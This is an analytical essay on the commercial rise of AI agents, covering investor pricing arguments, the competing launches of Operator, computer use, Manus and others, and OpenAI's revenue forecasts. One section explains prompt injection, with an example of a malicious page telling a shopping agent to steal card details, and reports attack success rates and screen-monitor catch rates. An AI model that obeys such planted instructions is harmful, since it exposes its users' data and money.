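Investors who had watched actual prices came to a similar view. F-Prime Capital's *How much labor spend will AI capture?* uses customer support as an example. About 40% of a typical support budget goes to fixed costs, such as managers, and the other 60% to the people answering questions. AI might take over 75% of their work, if all goes well. Sellers such as Sierra often charge around $1 for a conversation that costs $5 to $10 with a person, or 10% to 20% as much. AI sellers would therefore receive 60% × 75% × 10% to 20%, or 4.5% to 9% of the original budget. F-Prime's own estimate is a little higher, at 10% to 20%, and it expects spending on software to double or triple.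 That would be a very good result for the software industry, but investors had been talking about a market 10 to 30 times larger.

Reported prices for agents vary widely. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026) gives Sierra's price as $5 for each resolved case, compared with $20 for a person. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that agents sell for 75% to 100% of a salary in markets where employers urgently need people and cannot find them. Rampell anticipated this case in 2024, when he pointed out that an airline cannot train thousands of support staff overnight after a computer failure. But sellers can charge that much only while agents are also scarce, and copying an agent takes much less time than training a nurse.

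The table applies these prices to the $4.6 trillion. The last column uses F-Prime's assumption that AI can do 75% of the work covered by 60% of the budget, or 45% overall.

| Price of AI work, as a share of the human cost | Source of the price | Revenue if AI does all the work | Revenue if AI does 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | F-Prime Capital, low end | $460 billion | $207 billion |
| 20% | F-Prime Capital, high end | $920 billion | $414 billion |
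| 25% | TBPN Digest, on Sierra | $1.15 trillion | $518 billion |
| 75% | Tunguz, low end | $3.45 trillion | $1.55 trillion |

In the last column, sellers would have to charge about 29% of the human cost to reach $600 billion. According to Buteau, Cahn's estimate of that target was $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026, although by then Cahn also thought AI for coding had made the path to revenue clearer.

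This may be too pessimistic, because the table holds the amount of work fixed and people usually buy more when prices fall. Sequoia's example was penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its systems. Human testers are so expensive that most companies hire them only when a rule requires it, but with a cheap agent they could test continuously. At a tenth of the price, customers would need to buy ten times as much work to spend the same amount. That could happen with security tests, but it is hard to imagine for tax returns. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* cites anecdotal signs that much of current spending on AI models already goes to work that nobody paid for before. It also argues that sellers of AI work can keep charging the old human price only where they have market power.

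Companies have nevertheless kept quoting the total wage bill, and the totals have grown. Anthropic's figure is $30 trillion. The DSHR's Blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) ridicules SpaceX's claim of a $28.5 trillion market, which includes $22.7 trillion for AI applications in business. At 10% of the $22.7 trillion, SpaceX and all its competitors would have $2.27 trillion to share.

### The three-cent claim

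A much lower price began to circulate in 2026. Beliūnas (2026) wrote in *Sequoia's "Services"* that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. He concluded that when AI does the work, labor budgets "evaporate" rather than going to sellers of AI. If that rate applied generally, the $4.6 trillion would shrink to $138 billion.

The number comes from a much narrower study, *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), which used payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Stevens took firms that were hiring through online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, before ChatGPT came out, and compared those that had relied on freelancers most with those that had relied on them least. He tracked what both groups paid the marketplaces, and what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic, until the third quarter of 2025. In the quarter of firms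 that had relied on freelancers most, AI spending rose by three cents for each dollar that freelance spending fell. In the next quarter of firms, it rose by 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is most likely between the two.

So the study covers freelancers, not employees. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains that freelancers would be replaced first because a firm can let their contracts run out without paying severance, and their work is usually small, well-defined tasks such as writing a blog post. The three-cent figure may also be too low. Stevens reports that AI's share of spending at the most exposed firms rose by 0.8 percentage points while the freelancers' share fell by 15, which works out to about five cents of AI spending for each dollar cut from freelancers. He also could not see what firms spent on engineers or servers to use the models, and he left out payments to Google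 and Microsoft.

The most important gap for the investors' argument is that Stevens counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as sellers of AI. A firm that replaced its freelancers with a company like Sierra would appear to have spent nothing on AI. The study therefore measures roughly what it costs a firm to do the work itself with a general model, not the price of service-as-software, though a low in-house cost limits what anyone else can charge.

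Across all the firms, freelance marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14% between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%. The increase was more than five times the decrease, so the data don't show budgets simply disappearing. Most of the money spent on AI must have come from outside the freelance budget, and some of it probably paid for new work.

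Employees have been harder to replace. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) with other researchers and central banks, American executives expected AI to reduce their headcount by an average of 1.2% over three years. The $4.6 trillion argument holds only if the cuts are much larger than that, or if there is a great deal of new work.

### Which came first, the argument or the ability

Two of these three firms made their case before any reasoning model was on sale. Chen and Gupta (2024) wrote in *A System of Agents brings Service-as-Software to life* on October 31 that Foundation Capital had described the shift six months earlier. That dates the original essay to about the end of April, more than four months before OpenAI released o1. Foundation Capital was already calling agents capable of making complex decisions and working autonomously that spring, when the best model in the original OSWorld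 paper completed 12.2% of the benchmark's desktop tasks. Rampell's post appeared three weeks before o1.

Some investors had also put money behind the idea. Cognition, a start-up building a coding agent, demonstrated it in March 2024. According to Foundation Capital, Cognition raised money at a $2 billion valuation a month later without having released a product to the public.

Sequoia's essay fits the capability explanation better. Sequoia wrote that the market for services opened up "thanks to agentic reasoning", and treated o1 as the most important new model of the year. It acknowledged that o1 was weaker in open-ended work such as writing. But Stefan Leichenauer, an engineering executive at the technology company SandboxAQ, told ITPro that fully autonomous AI was still "a few breakthroughs away".

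On balance, the order of events favors the commercial explanation, because investors wanted agents and had worked out how to charge for them while the agents still failed at most tasks. But investors did not give OpenAI its goal, since it had been aiming at systems that could do most paid work since at least 2018. Money was also not enough by itself. Adept had early funding, but Amazon had in effect absorbed it by the summer of 2024.

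The essays are also better evidence of what investors wanted than of what agents could do, because their publishers owned shares in the companies they described. Foundation Capital names two of its investments as examples: Wizia, which automates sales emails, and AirMDR, which sells a virtual security analyst. Sierra, the model for pricing by outcome, is one of Sequoia's investments, according to TBPN Digest. The essays were also partly advertisements aimed at founders. Foundation Capital's ends with an email address for anyone building such a company.

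Sequoia was writing for founders and fund investors, and it did not expect model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to compete with them. It predicted that these developers would "stop at the API", the interface through which other companies' programs use a model and pay for each use. Sequoia reasoned that every industry has its own messy procedures, which great researchers have no desire to learn. It expected start-ups to handle those procedures and charge for the finished work.

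That would have been a poor bargain for the model developers. Sequoia mentions in the same essay that the price of using GPT-4 had fallen 98% in about a year. Foundation Capital reported that computing made up 22% of AI start-ups' expenses. If start-ups earned the $460 billion and spent 22% of it on computing, model developers and cloud companies would divide about $100 billion. A developer that sold agents directly could keep much more. The investors' argument therefore gave developers a commercial reason to ignore Sequoia's prediction, and OpenAI was soon considering agent prices closer to salaries than to subscriptions. When Sequoia restated its case in 2026, it began by saying that founders were now asking what would happen when the next version of Claude turned their product into a feature.

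## October 2024 to July 2025: rival launches

Within about nine months of Sequoia's prediction that model developers would "stop at the API", Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released their own agents. Anthropic was first, on October 22, 2024, when it began a public test of computer use, a model's ability to operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Only software developers could use it, by connecting Claude to their own programs. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes it as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude made mistakes even while staff were recording the launch demonstrations, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. It once stopped a long screen recording by accident, losing the footage, and another time it left a programming task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

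Google followed on December 11 with Gemini 2.0, a model that could run code and use tools such as Google Search. Anyone could chat with an experimental version, but only "trusted testers" could use Project Mariner, an early prototype of an agent that clicked and typed in a user's Chrome browser. Google was readier to sell Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Citron (2024) announced it for paying subscribers the same day in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*.

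OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025. It filled in forms, ordered groceries and booked tables in a browser on OpenAI's servers, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI called it a "research preview" and acknowledged that it had trouble with slideshows and calendars. Only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it. In February Pro subscribers also got deep research, which had the same name as Google's product. According to VentureBeat, it searched the web through a text-only browser and compiled long reports. OpenAI warned that it sometimes made up facts.

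Coding agents came out over the same months. Anthropic released Claude Code on February 24 as a limited research preview for developers. It read a codebase, edited files and ran tests from the programmer's command line. OpenAI released Codex on May 16 as a research preview for its more expensive plans. It could work on several programming tasks at once on OpenAI's servers. Google had first shown a similar agent, Jules, in December, and opened it to the public on May 20 as a free test version with a daily limit. In March, a small Chinese company released Manus, a general agent, by invitation only.

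OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on July 17, 2025. It combined Operator with deep research and could also run code and make slides and spreadsheets. It was OpenAI's first general agent available at launch to subscribers on the $20 plan as well as the $200 Pro plan. The $20 plan allowed 40 messages a month and the Pro plan allowed 400. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says the slides could look "rudimentary". The agent reached business and university plans on August 8, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes.

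### Signs that a rival forced a launch

Journalists described these launches as a race from the beginning. The day after Anthropic's launch, The Information ran the headline "Anthropic Pulls Ahead in the AI Agent Race". But companies can develop similar products at the same time without pushing one another to launch sooner. Signs that a rival forced a launch could include a company releasing a product it knew was faulty, a launch date that changed after the rival's launch, or staff admitting to the pressure.

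Nearly all of these agents launched with faults that their developers admitted. Computer use completed only 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld when Anthropic released it, and Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that all of Operator's demonstrations showed tasks that were already easy without an agent. These faults are fairly weak evidence that rivalry rushed the launches. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were releasing early to get feedback, and a company without rivals might do the same, because it's hard to find out how an agent fails on real websites without letting people use it.

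Evidence that a company moved a launch date in response to a rival would be better, but outsiders rarely know the original date. The closest example is from late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published its low-cost reasoning model, when Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He did not say which ones. OpenAI released deep research within a week.

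The best account from an employee comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on Codex and then left OpenAI. He wrote in a July 2025 blog post that the company had set a goal in November 2024 of building a coding agent. He gave two explanations for the launch. By February, he recalled, the team was feeling pressure to release an agent, and models had clearly become really useful for programming. Engineers then built Codex in seven weeks, so they started around the end of March, a month after Claude Code came out.

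### OpenAI's delay over prompt injection

The main evidence against a simple race is that OpenAI apparently held its agent back, reportedly because of prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. A language model receives its user's request and the text of the page in the same stream, and can't reliably distinguish the words it should obey from the rest. Landymore, in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, repeats an example from The Information. A user asks an agent to buy a product, and the agent lands on a malicious site with instructions to forget the purchase, open the user's email and steal their credit card details. The same attack can work on a chatbot, but a chatbot usually can't open the user's email.

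The Information reported in early January 2025 that this risk had delayed Operator. Some OpenAI employees were surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude in releasing computer use anyway. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), an older article updated with the new report.

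The older article makes the delay look smaller. Published on November 14, three weeks after Anthropic's launch, it cites a Bloomberg story that OpenAI's executives had already told staff to expect a January release. Operator did come out in January, so if prompt injection delayed it, most of the delay must have happened before mid-November. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) also reports that OpenAI had said its agent would not arrive until 2025. Employees of a company that is running late also have an obvious reason to attribute the delay to caution.

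On *The AI Show Episode 130*, from Marketing AI Institute, host Paul Roetzer suggested a more mundane reason for OpenAI's delay. He thought the company knew that agents didn't work yet and preferred to spend its limited computing on products that did, such as o1. He also guessed that Anthropic had gone first because it was trying to raise billions of dollars and needed something to demonstrate. Anthropic was in talks that January to raise $2 billion at a $60 billion valuation, but Roetzer had no inside information. He wrongly said that Claude's version had no connection to the internet; Anthropic had kept the model offline only during training.

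Anthropic gave a safety reason for releasing computer use early. It ranks its models by AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and Claude was then at level 2. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use at that level and learn about its problems "before the stakes are too high" than to add it to a model that already posed catastrophic risks. This argument is reasonable, and the opportunity was short, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards seven months later. But the early launch date was also the best one for Anthropic's sales and fundraising, so we can't tell from the argument which consideration decided the timing.

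OpenAI let two rivals show their agents before it launched Operator. I think this delay is some evidence that OpenAI did not have to answer every launch, but not much, because it could wait while neither rival was selling to ordinary consumers. Anthropic's agent was for developers and Google's was for testers, so Operator was still the first of the three that the public could subscribe to.

### What each company warned about

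Anthropic left most of the protection to its customers. It had trained Claude to recognize prompt injections, but its documentation for computer use, quoted in Willison (2024), also advised developers to run Claude on a separate virtual machine, keep sensitive data away from it, let it visit only the websites it needed, and have a person supervise sensitive tasks. Anthropic also built programs to detect misuse and, with the US election two weeks away, steered Claude away from posting on social media and registering web domains. Its launch posts give no figure for how often attacks succeeded.

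Google let Project Mariner type, scroll and click only in the user's active browser tab, and required the user's confirmation before a purchase. Google wrote in Pichai's announcement that it was still working to make Mariner prioritize the user's instructions over an attacker's, but again gave no figures.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is much more detailed. OpenAI collected 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions of the model. They succeeded 62% of the time with no defenses, 47% when the model was told to be careful, and 23% after further training. A second model watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected an attack. It caught 99% of 77 attempts and interrupted normal work on about one screen in 300. The monitor had caught 79% until a testing session turned up new attacks, and OpenAI raised the rate to 99% within a day. The 99% therefore applies to attacks OpenAI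 already knew about.

OpenAI also found that, without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks, five of them serious or hard to undo. For example, it sent an email to the wrong person and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI trained it to ask before taking such actions, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%. If the serious errors fell by the same proportion, about one task in 200 would still have included one. Operator also refused banking transactions, and on email sites it stopped when the user looked away.

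OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic had some basis, but Anthropic was selling to developers, who can set up a virtual machine, while OpenAI was selling to consumers, who can't be expected to do that to order groceries. When OpenAI offered Operator's model to developers in March, it kept some of Operator's automatic checks and gave developers nearly the same advice Anthropic had given in October, to isolate the model and supervise it.

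ChatGPT Agent is harder to defend. In January OpenAI promised to bring Operator into ChatGPT once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". In May it moved Operator to a version of o3, which lowered the success rate of attacks from 23% to 20% on the set of 31 that OpenAI had collected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the July product with both versions of Operator. Higher scores are better in every row.

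| Share of test cases handled correctly | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Refusing to fetch private data for an attacker | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Asking before consequential actions | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

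ChatGPT Agent did worse than the version of Operator it replaced on four of the five tests, although two of the differences are small. The first three rows cover tests of the model alone, without OpenAI's other defenses. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory to keep attackers from extracting data from it, and in testing the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. OpenAI also applied its strictest biological safeguards without definite evidence that the model needed them. Still, it acknowledged that the new agent's "overall risk profile is higher", and released it to far more people than had used Operator. This release suggests commercial pressure more strongly than an early test with admitted faults does, because OpenAI could have learned a good deal from Pro subscribers alone.

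If OpenAI had waited for a complete defense against prompt injection, it would still be waiting. In December 2025 it conceded that the problem might never be fully solved (Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). By August 2026 attacks hidden in outside content still succeeded against its GPT-5.6 models about 3% to 4% of the time (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). At that rate, an attack that reached a thousand agents would succeed against about 30 to 40 of them.

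### Manus

Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, built Manus without a frontier model of its own. The company was known for Monica, a browser add-on that gave people access to other companies' chatbots. On March 6, 2025, it released a video of Manus sorting résumés, researching apartments and analyzing stocks. It said Manus had beaten OpenAI's deep research on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Access was by invitation, and within days people were reportedly reselling invitations for thousands of dollars.

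Soon a user got Manus to output files from its virtual computer, which suggested that it was running on Claude. Yichao Ji, one of the founders, confirmed this. Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and customized versions of Qwen, Alibaba's freely available model, and it controlled web pages with the open-source program Browser Use. Butterfly Effect had added a virtual computer, a set of tools and much the same loop as AutoGPT, which had rarely completed tasks two years earlier. Manus was better engineered than AutoGPT, but the biggest difference was probably the model.

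Within days of Manus's launch, a few contributors to MetaGPT, an open-source project, published a free imitation called OpenManus. They said the prototype had taken them three hours.

Manus was not reliable either. When a TechCrunch reviewer asked it to order a fried chicken sandwich, it crashed on the first attempt and failed to complete the order on the second. It also couldn't book a flight. Seven weeks after the launch, the venture capital firm Benchmark still led a $75 million investment that valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million.

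Anthropic first put Claude 3.5 Sonnet on sale in June 2024, which is the important fact for the capability explanation. From then on, any competent team could rent most of what it needed to build a rough general agent. Frontier developers therefore faced competition from their own customers, and a developer that held back its own agent could not stop others from building one on its model unless it also stopped selling access to the model.

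Butterfly Effect wanted to make money from Manus, and Anthropic sold access to Claude because it needed revenue, so Manus doesn't prove that agents would have appeared without commercial incentives. OpenManus is better evidence because its developers gave it away, but they were imitating a commercial product. Benchmark's investment is easier to interpret. The firm paid for an agent that often failed and a company that depended on its suppliers' models, which is what one would expect if investors were buying the prospect of replacing labor.

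The company moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off most of its staff in China. In December it said that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million, and at the end of that month Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the acquisition in January 2026, and in April the Chinese government prohibited it and told the companies to undo it.

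### Parallel work

The launches came too close together for each to be a response to the one before. Google showed Project Mariner 50 days after Anthropic released computer use, and OpenAI released Operator six weeks later. In that time a company can build the product around a model, as OpenAI did with Codex, but it would struggle to collect the data, train a model to use a screen and test it.

There is also direct evidence that the work began earlier. In February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's launch, news reports described OpenAI building software to take over a user's device. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) traces the model behind Operator to "years of foundational research", and the credits support this. Operator's research leads included Reiichiro Nakano, who had led the work on WebGPT in 2021, and its core contributors included Shunyu Yao, who had worked on ReAct. The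 press knew about Google's Mariner, then called Project Jarvis, within days of Anthropic's launch. The Decoder reported in November that Google planned to release it with the next Gemini model in December, and Google kept to that plan.

The products' similarities and release dates show the rivalry more clearly. In *Introducing Operator*, Willison (2025) wrote that Operator's interface looked very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration. In April 2025 OpenAI released Codex CLI, a command-line coding agent much like Claude Code, and Google followed with Gemini CLI in June. OpenAI released its Codex agent four days before Google's annual developer conference. Google opened Jules to the public at the conference, and Anthropic made Claude Code generally available two days later. Companies set conference dates months ahead, so the timing is weak evidence of when the agents were ready, but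 it suggests that no company wanted to be without a coding agent that week.

Parallel development best explains Project Mariner, Operator and Jules, because all three were under way before the rival launches that might seem to have prompted them. Google also limited Mariner to testers while it was slow and inaccurate. Anthropic's computer use feature was the first of its kind, so it could not have been a response to a rival's product, although Anthropic may have hurried to be first. Claude Code also came out before its closest rivals.

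OpenAI's deep research is the most likely case of a rival affecting a release date, given its borrowed name and Altman's promise a few days earlier. But OpenAI built it on a version of o3 trained for browsing, and that training can't have started in the week after DeepSeek's release. French-Owen's account implies that Codex fits both readings. Without competitors, OpenAI would probably still have released a coding agent in 2025, but perhaps not after a seven-week sprint.

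ChatGPT Agent fits neither reading well. OpenAI had planned since January to merge Operator into ChatGPT, and had noticed that many Operator requests were better suited to deep research. No rival's launch explains why it did this in July, with a model that was in some ways easier to attack. A more likely explanation is OpenAI's own plans for the year, which included a good deal of revenue from agents. ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users within months, according to The Information.

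## February to December 2025: OpenAI's forecasts for agent revenue, and the result

OpenAI presented its plans for agents to investors in early 2025, and The Information obtained many of the figures. Siegler's *Microsoft Outsources OpenAI's Ambitions to SoftBank* quotes The Information's February report that OpenAI expected revenue to more than triple that year, from $3.7 billion to over $12.5 billion. In March The Information reported what OpenAI might charge for agents, and in April it published forecasts for each product up to 2029.

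The cheapest agents, for "high-income knowledge workers", would cost $2,000 a month and do jobs such as evaluating sales leads, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees*. An agent for software development would cost $10,000 a month, and one for PhD-level research $20,000. OpenAI's most expensive individual ChatGPT plan cost $200 a month at the time.

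At $10,000 a month, a coding agent would cost $120,000 a year, close to what an American programmer earns. OpenAI was apparently comparing its agents with employees, as venture capital firms had been advising start-ups to do. But high computing costs could also explain part of the price. Altman had said that even the $200 plan lost money because "people use it much more than we expected", Sherwood News reported. An agent that works for hours uses far more computing than a person typing questions, so OpenAI would probably have had to charge heavy users more than $200 regardless of wages.

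### A quarter of the forecast

The table gives the April forecast by product, from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. The amounts are rounded, so the 2029 figures add up to slightly more than the total.

| Source of revenue | 2025 | 2029 | Growth | Share in 2025 | Share in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscriptions | $8 billion | $50 billion | 6 times | 62% | 40% |
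| Sale of model access to other companies (API) | $2 billion | $22 billion | 11 times | 15% | 18% |
| Agents | $3 billion | $29 billion | 10 times | 23% | 23% |
| Free users and other new products | none | $25 billion | – | 0% | 20% |
| Total | $13 billion | $125 billion | 10 times | | |

OpenAI expected both its agent revenue and its total revenue to grow about tenfold in four years. Agents would bring in 23% of revenue at the start and end of that period, with a dip to about 19% in 2027. ChatGPT subscriptions would lose share, nearly all of it to advertising, sales commissions or other ways of earning money from people who used ChatGPT for free.

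On these figures, agents alone would earn less than three-fifths as much as ChatGPT. The Information's opening paragraph, reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* (2025), made agents sound more important by grouping them with other new products and saying that together they would outsell ChatGPT by the end of the decade. The combined forecast was $54 billion, compared with $50 billion for ChatGPT.

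Earning $29 billion in a year would take about 1.2 million agents at $2,000 a month, or 120,000 at $20,000. ChatGPT's $50 billion would take more than 200 million subscriptions at $20 a month. A $2,000 agent brings in as much as 100 of those subscriptions, so a few hundred large employers could have supplied most of the agent revenue. The agent forecast was also small next to the labor budgets that investors had been adding up in 2024, at about 0.6% of Foundation Capital's $4.6 trillion figure.

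The Information wrote in an April newsletter that the forecasts went "a long way in explaining" why investors thought OpenAI was worth $260 billion. If investors valued every dollar of 2029 revenue equally, agents would account for about $60 billion of that, a large sum for products that barely existed. The other $200 billion would come from other revenue, mostly ChatGPT's.

Agents look more important in OpenAI's forecast of when it would stop losing money. It expected to burn through $46 billion from 2025 to 2028, and then to take in nearly $12 billion more than it spent in 2029. It also expected a gross margin of almost 70% that year. At that margin, the $29 billion forecast from agents would contribute about $20 billion, so without agents (and with other costs unchanged) OpenAI would still have burned about $8 billion in 2029. Removing the API or the revenue from free users instead would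 also have led to a loss that year, so agents were one of several sources of revenue that the plan depended on.

Skeptics objected more to OpenAI's total revenue forecast than to its forecast for agents. Battelle Media's *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years* (2025) calculates that revenue would have to double every year for five years. By comparison, Google grew by about 70% a year in the five years after 2003, Facebook by nearly 50% a year around its stock listing, and Apple by 39% a year from 2003 to 2008. The objection applies even without agents in the forecast, because the rest of the company had to grow just as fast.

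A forecast that ends in 2029 can't include everything investors were paying for. An investor could have bought OpenAI's shares because they believed agents would eventually do a large share of the world's paid work, and treated the next five years as a beginning. We can't tell from the forecasts how many investors thought this way, but they show that OpenAI was not promising this outcome by any date that investors could soon check.

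### How much SoftBank was spending on agents

SoftBank, the Japanese technology and investment group, was OpenAI's largest new investor and a very large customer. On February 3, 2025, it promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. OpenAI also forecast $3 billion in revenue from agents in 2025, and both of The Decoder's articles describe SoftBank's money as being for agents. On that reading, one of OpenAI's own investors had promised all of its forecast agent revenue for the year before most of the agents existed.

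The original announcement was broader. SoftBank Group (2025) said it would spend the money "to deploy OpenAI's solutions across its group companies". The main one was Cristal intelligence, a planned system of agents that would connect to a company's own data and software. SoftBank's telecoms business hoped to use it to automate more than 100 million workflows. The announcement also covered existing tools such as ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organizations, but did not give separate spending figures for these tools and Cristal intelligence.

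Cristal intelligence then ran late. SoftBank and OpenAI had planned to set up a joint venture by the end of July to sell it to other Japanese companies, but in September The Star's *SoftBank, OpenAI Japan AI joint venture is delayed, source says* (2025) described the preparations as significantly behind schedule. The venture started on November 5, when SoftBank Group (2025) announced that customers would get the product, now spelled Crystal intelligence, in 2026 and that SoftBank's telecoms business would be its first user. SoftBank could already report about 2.5 million custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. In February 2026 SoftBank (2026) was still describing work on the system's quality, security and readiness.

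Most of what SoftBank used in 2025 was probably ChatGPT. By the autumn, OpenAI expected only $1.4 billion in agent revenue from all customers for the whole year. If that estimate was right, less than half of SoftBank's $3 billion could have gone to agents, as OpenAI counted them, even if SoftBank had been the only buyer. Neither company has published what SoftBank spent.

SoftBank's purchases would have supplied about a third of the revenue growth OpenAI expected in 2025. According to the February report that Siegler quotes, they also raised expected revenue slightly above what OpenAI had told investors the previous autumn. Adding the full $3 billion would have raised it much more, so SoftBank's money must largely have replaced revenue that OpenAI had expected from others.

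Siegler thought it might be a "gray area" for SoftBank to set OpenAI's valuation partly on revenue that SoftBank was providing. The $260 billion valuation was 20 times the revenue forecast for 2025. At that multiple, $3 billion of purchases would support $60 billion of the valuation, twice what SoftBank was about to invest. Investors don't value companies this mechanically, but a customer that owns shares in its supplier has reasons to buy that other customers don't. Its order is therefore poor evidence of how much businesses wanted agents.

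### What the investors' money depended on

SoftBank and OpenAI signed an investment agreement on March 31, 2025. Under the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), investors would put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, bringing its value to $300 billion. SoftBank would provide up to $30 billion and find co-investors for the rest. It expected to borrow much of the first payment, due in April, from Mizuho and other banks.

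Most of the money, $30 billion, was due in December. To receive the full amount, OpenAI had to restructure the for-profit company that its nonprofit parent controlled, so that investors who held unusual rights to the company's future profits could own shares. If OpenAI missed a deadline at the end of 2025 (or early 2026, in some circumstances), the payment would fall to $10 billion. OpenAI could then look for other investors to make up the difference, according to Fortune (2025). The $20 billion at risk was more than OpenAI then expected to burn in 2025 and 2026 together.

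SoftBank's published terms included no conditions about agents or revenue. Its stated reasons for investing did not mention agents either. It called OpenAI the partner closest to AGI and said that reaching AGI would take massive computing power. SoftBank was therefore putting more direct pressure on OpenAI's lawyers than on its product teams. It may still have cared a great deal about agents, since in February it had predicted to customers that OpenAI's reasoning models would "evolve into agents" that year.

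OpenAI finished the restructuring on October 28. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on December 26, and other investors put in $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). By then OpenAI had halved its agent forecast for the year and ChatGPT Agent had lost most of its users. The investment went ahead anyway, which suggests that investors were not paying mainly for agents.

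### The $100 billion definition of AGI

Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its biggest shareholder, reaching AGI would also have financial consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights to anything more advanced. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached AGI, but the Charter's phrase about outperforming people at "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle a dispute.

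In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as adding to the Charter's definition rather than replacing it.

The $100 billion in profits was a long way off. In early 2025, OpenAI forecast positive cash flow of about $12 billion in 2029 and $41 billion in 2030. Even if we count all of that as profit and ignore the earlier losses, the total is only a little over half the required amount. The agreement did refer to systems *able* to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued earlier that it had such systems.

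The $100 billion clause seems intended more to protect Microsoft than to turn OpenAI's research goal into a sales target. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and would not have wanted OpenAI to end the license by announcing AGI whenever it liked. The clause also doesn't favor agents in particular, since a chatbot with enough advertising could earn $100 billion too. OpenAI could not expect to earn that amount before the 2030s, so the target does little to explain why the company launched a product in July 2025.

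The companies soon dropped the arrangement. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interpreted as the end of the clause.

### What happened to ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI had told investors about agents priced at $2,000 a month or more. ChatGPT Agent, the general agent it launched in July 2025, came with a $20 subscription. Around the launch, four million of ChatGPT's 35 million paying subscribers, or about 11%, used the agent in a week. A few months later, fewer than one million did, a person who knew about the project told The Information.

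OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. Taken literally, that would have been 68 million people, almost twice the number paying for ChatGPT. The goal must have referred either to subscribers alone or to a later, free version. If it meant subscribers, ChatGPT Agent met the goal briefly before its usage fell to less than 3% of subscribers. Many early users were probably just curious.

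The Information's source said the main reason was that people didn't quite know what to do with a general agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent was slow and unreliable and had security problems, and that some subscribers didn't know it existed. The name "ChatGPT Agent" didn't help, because it told subscribers very little about what was new. ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code without the agent, and OpenAI had also called deep research an agent.

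These reasons are hard to separate. Suppose a task takes a person *t* minutes, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c* minutes. If the person has to do the task after every failure, the agent saves them *pt* − *c* minutes on average. For a five-minute restaurant booking, with *p* at 60% and *c* at three minutes, it saves no time. For a two-hour programming task, an agent that succeeds only half the time and needs 20 minutes of attention still saves 40 minutes. Most of what people do for themselves in a browser is short, so a general agent had to be very reliable to be useful to them. Someone who said they couldn't think of a use for it may have noticed that it wouldn't save them time.

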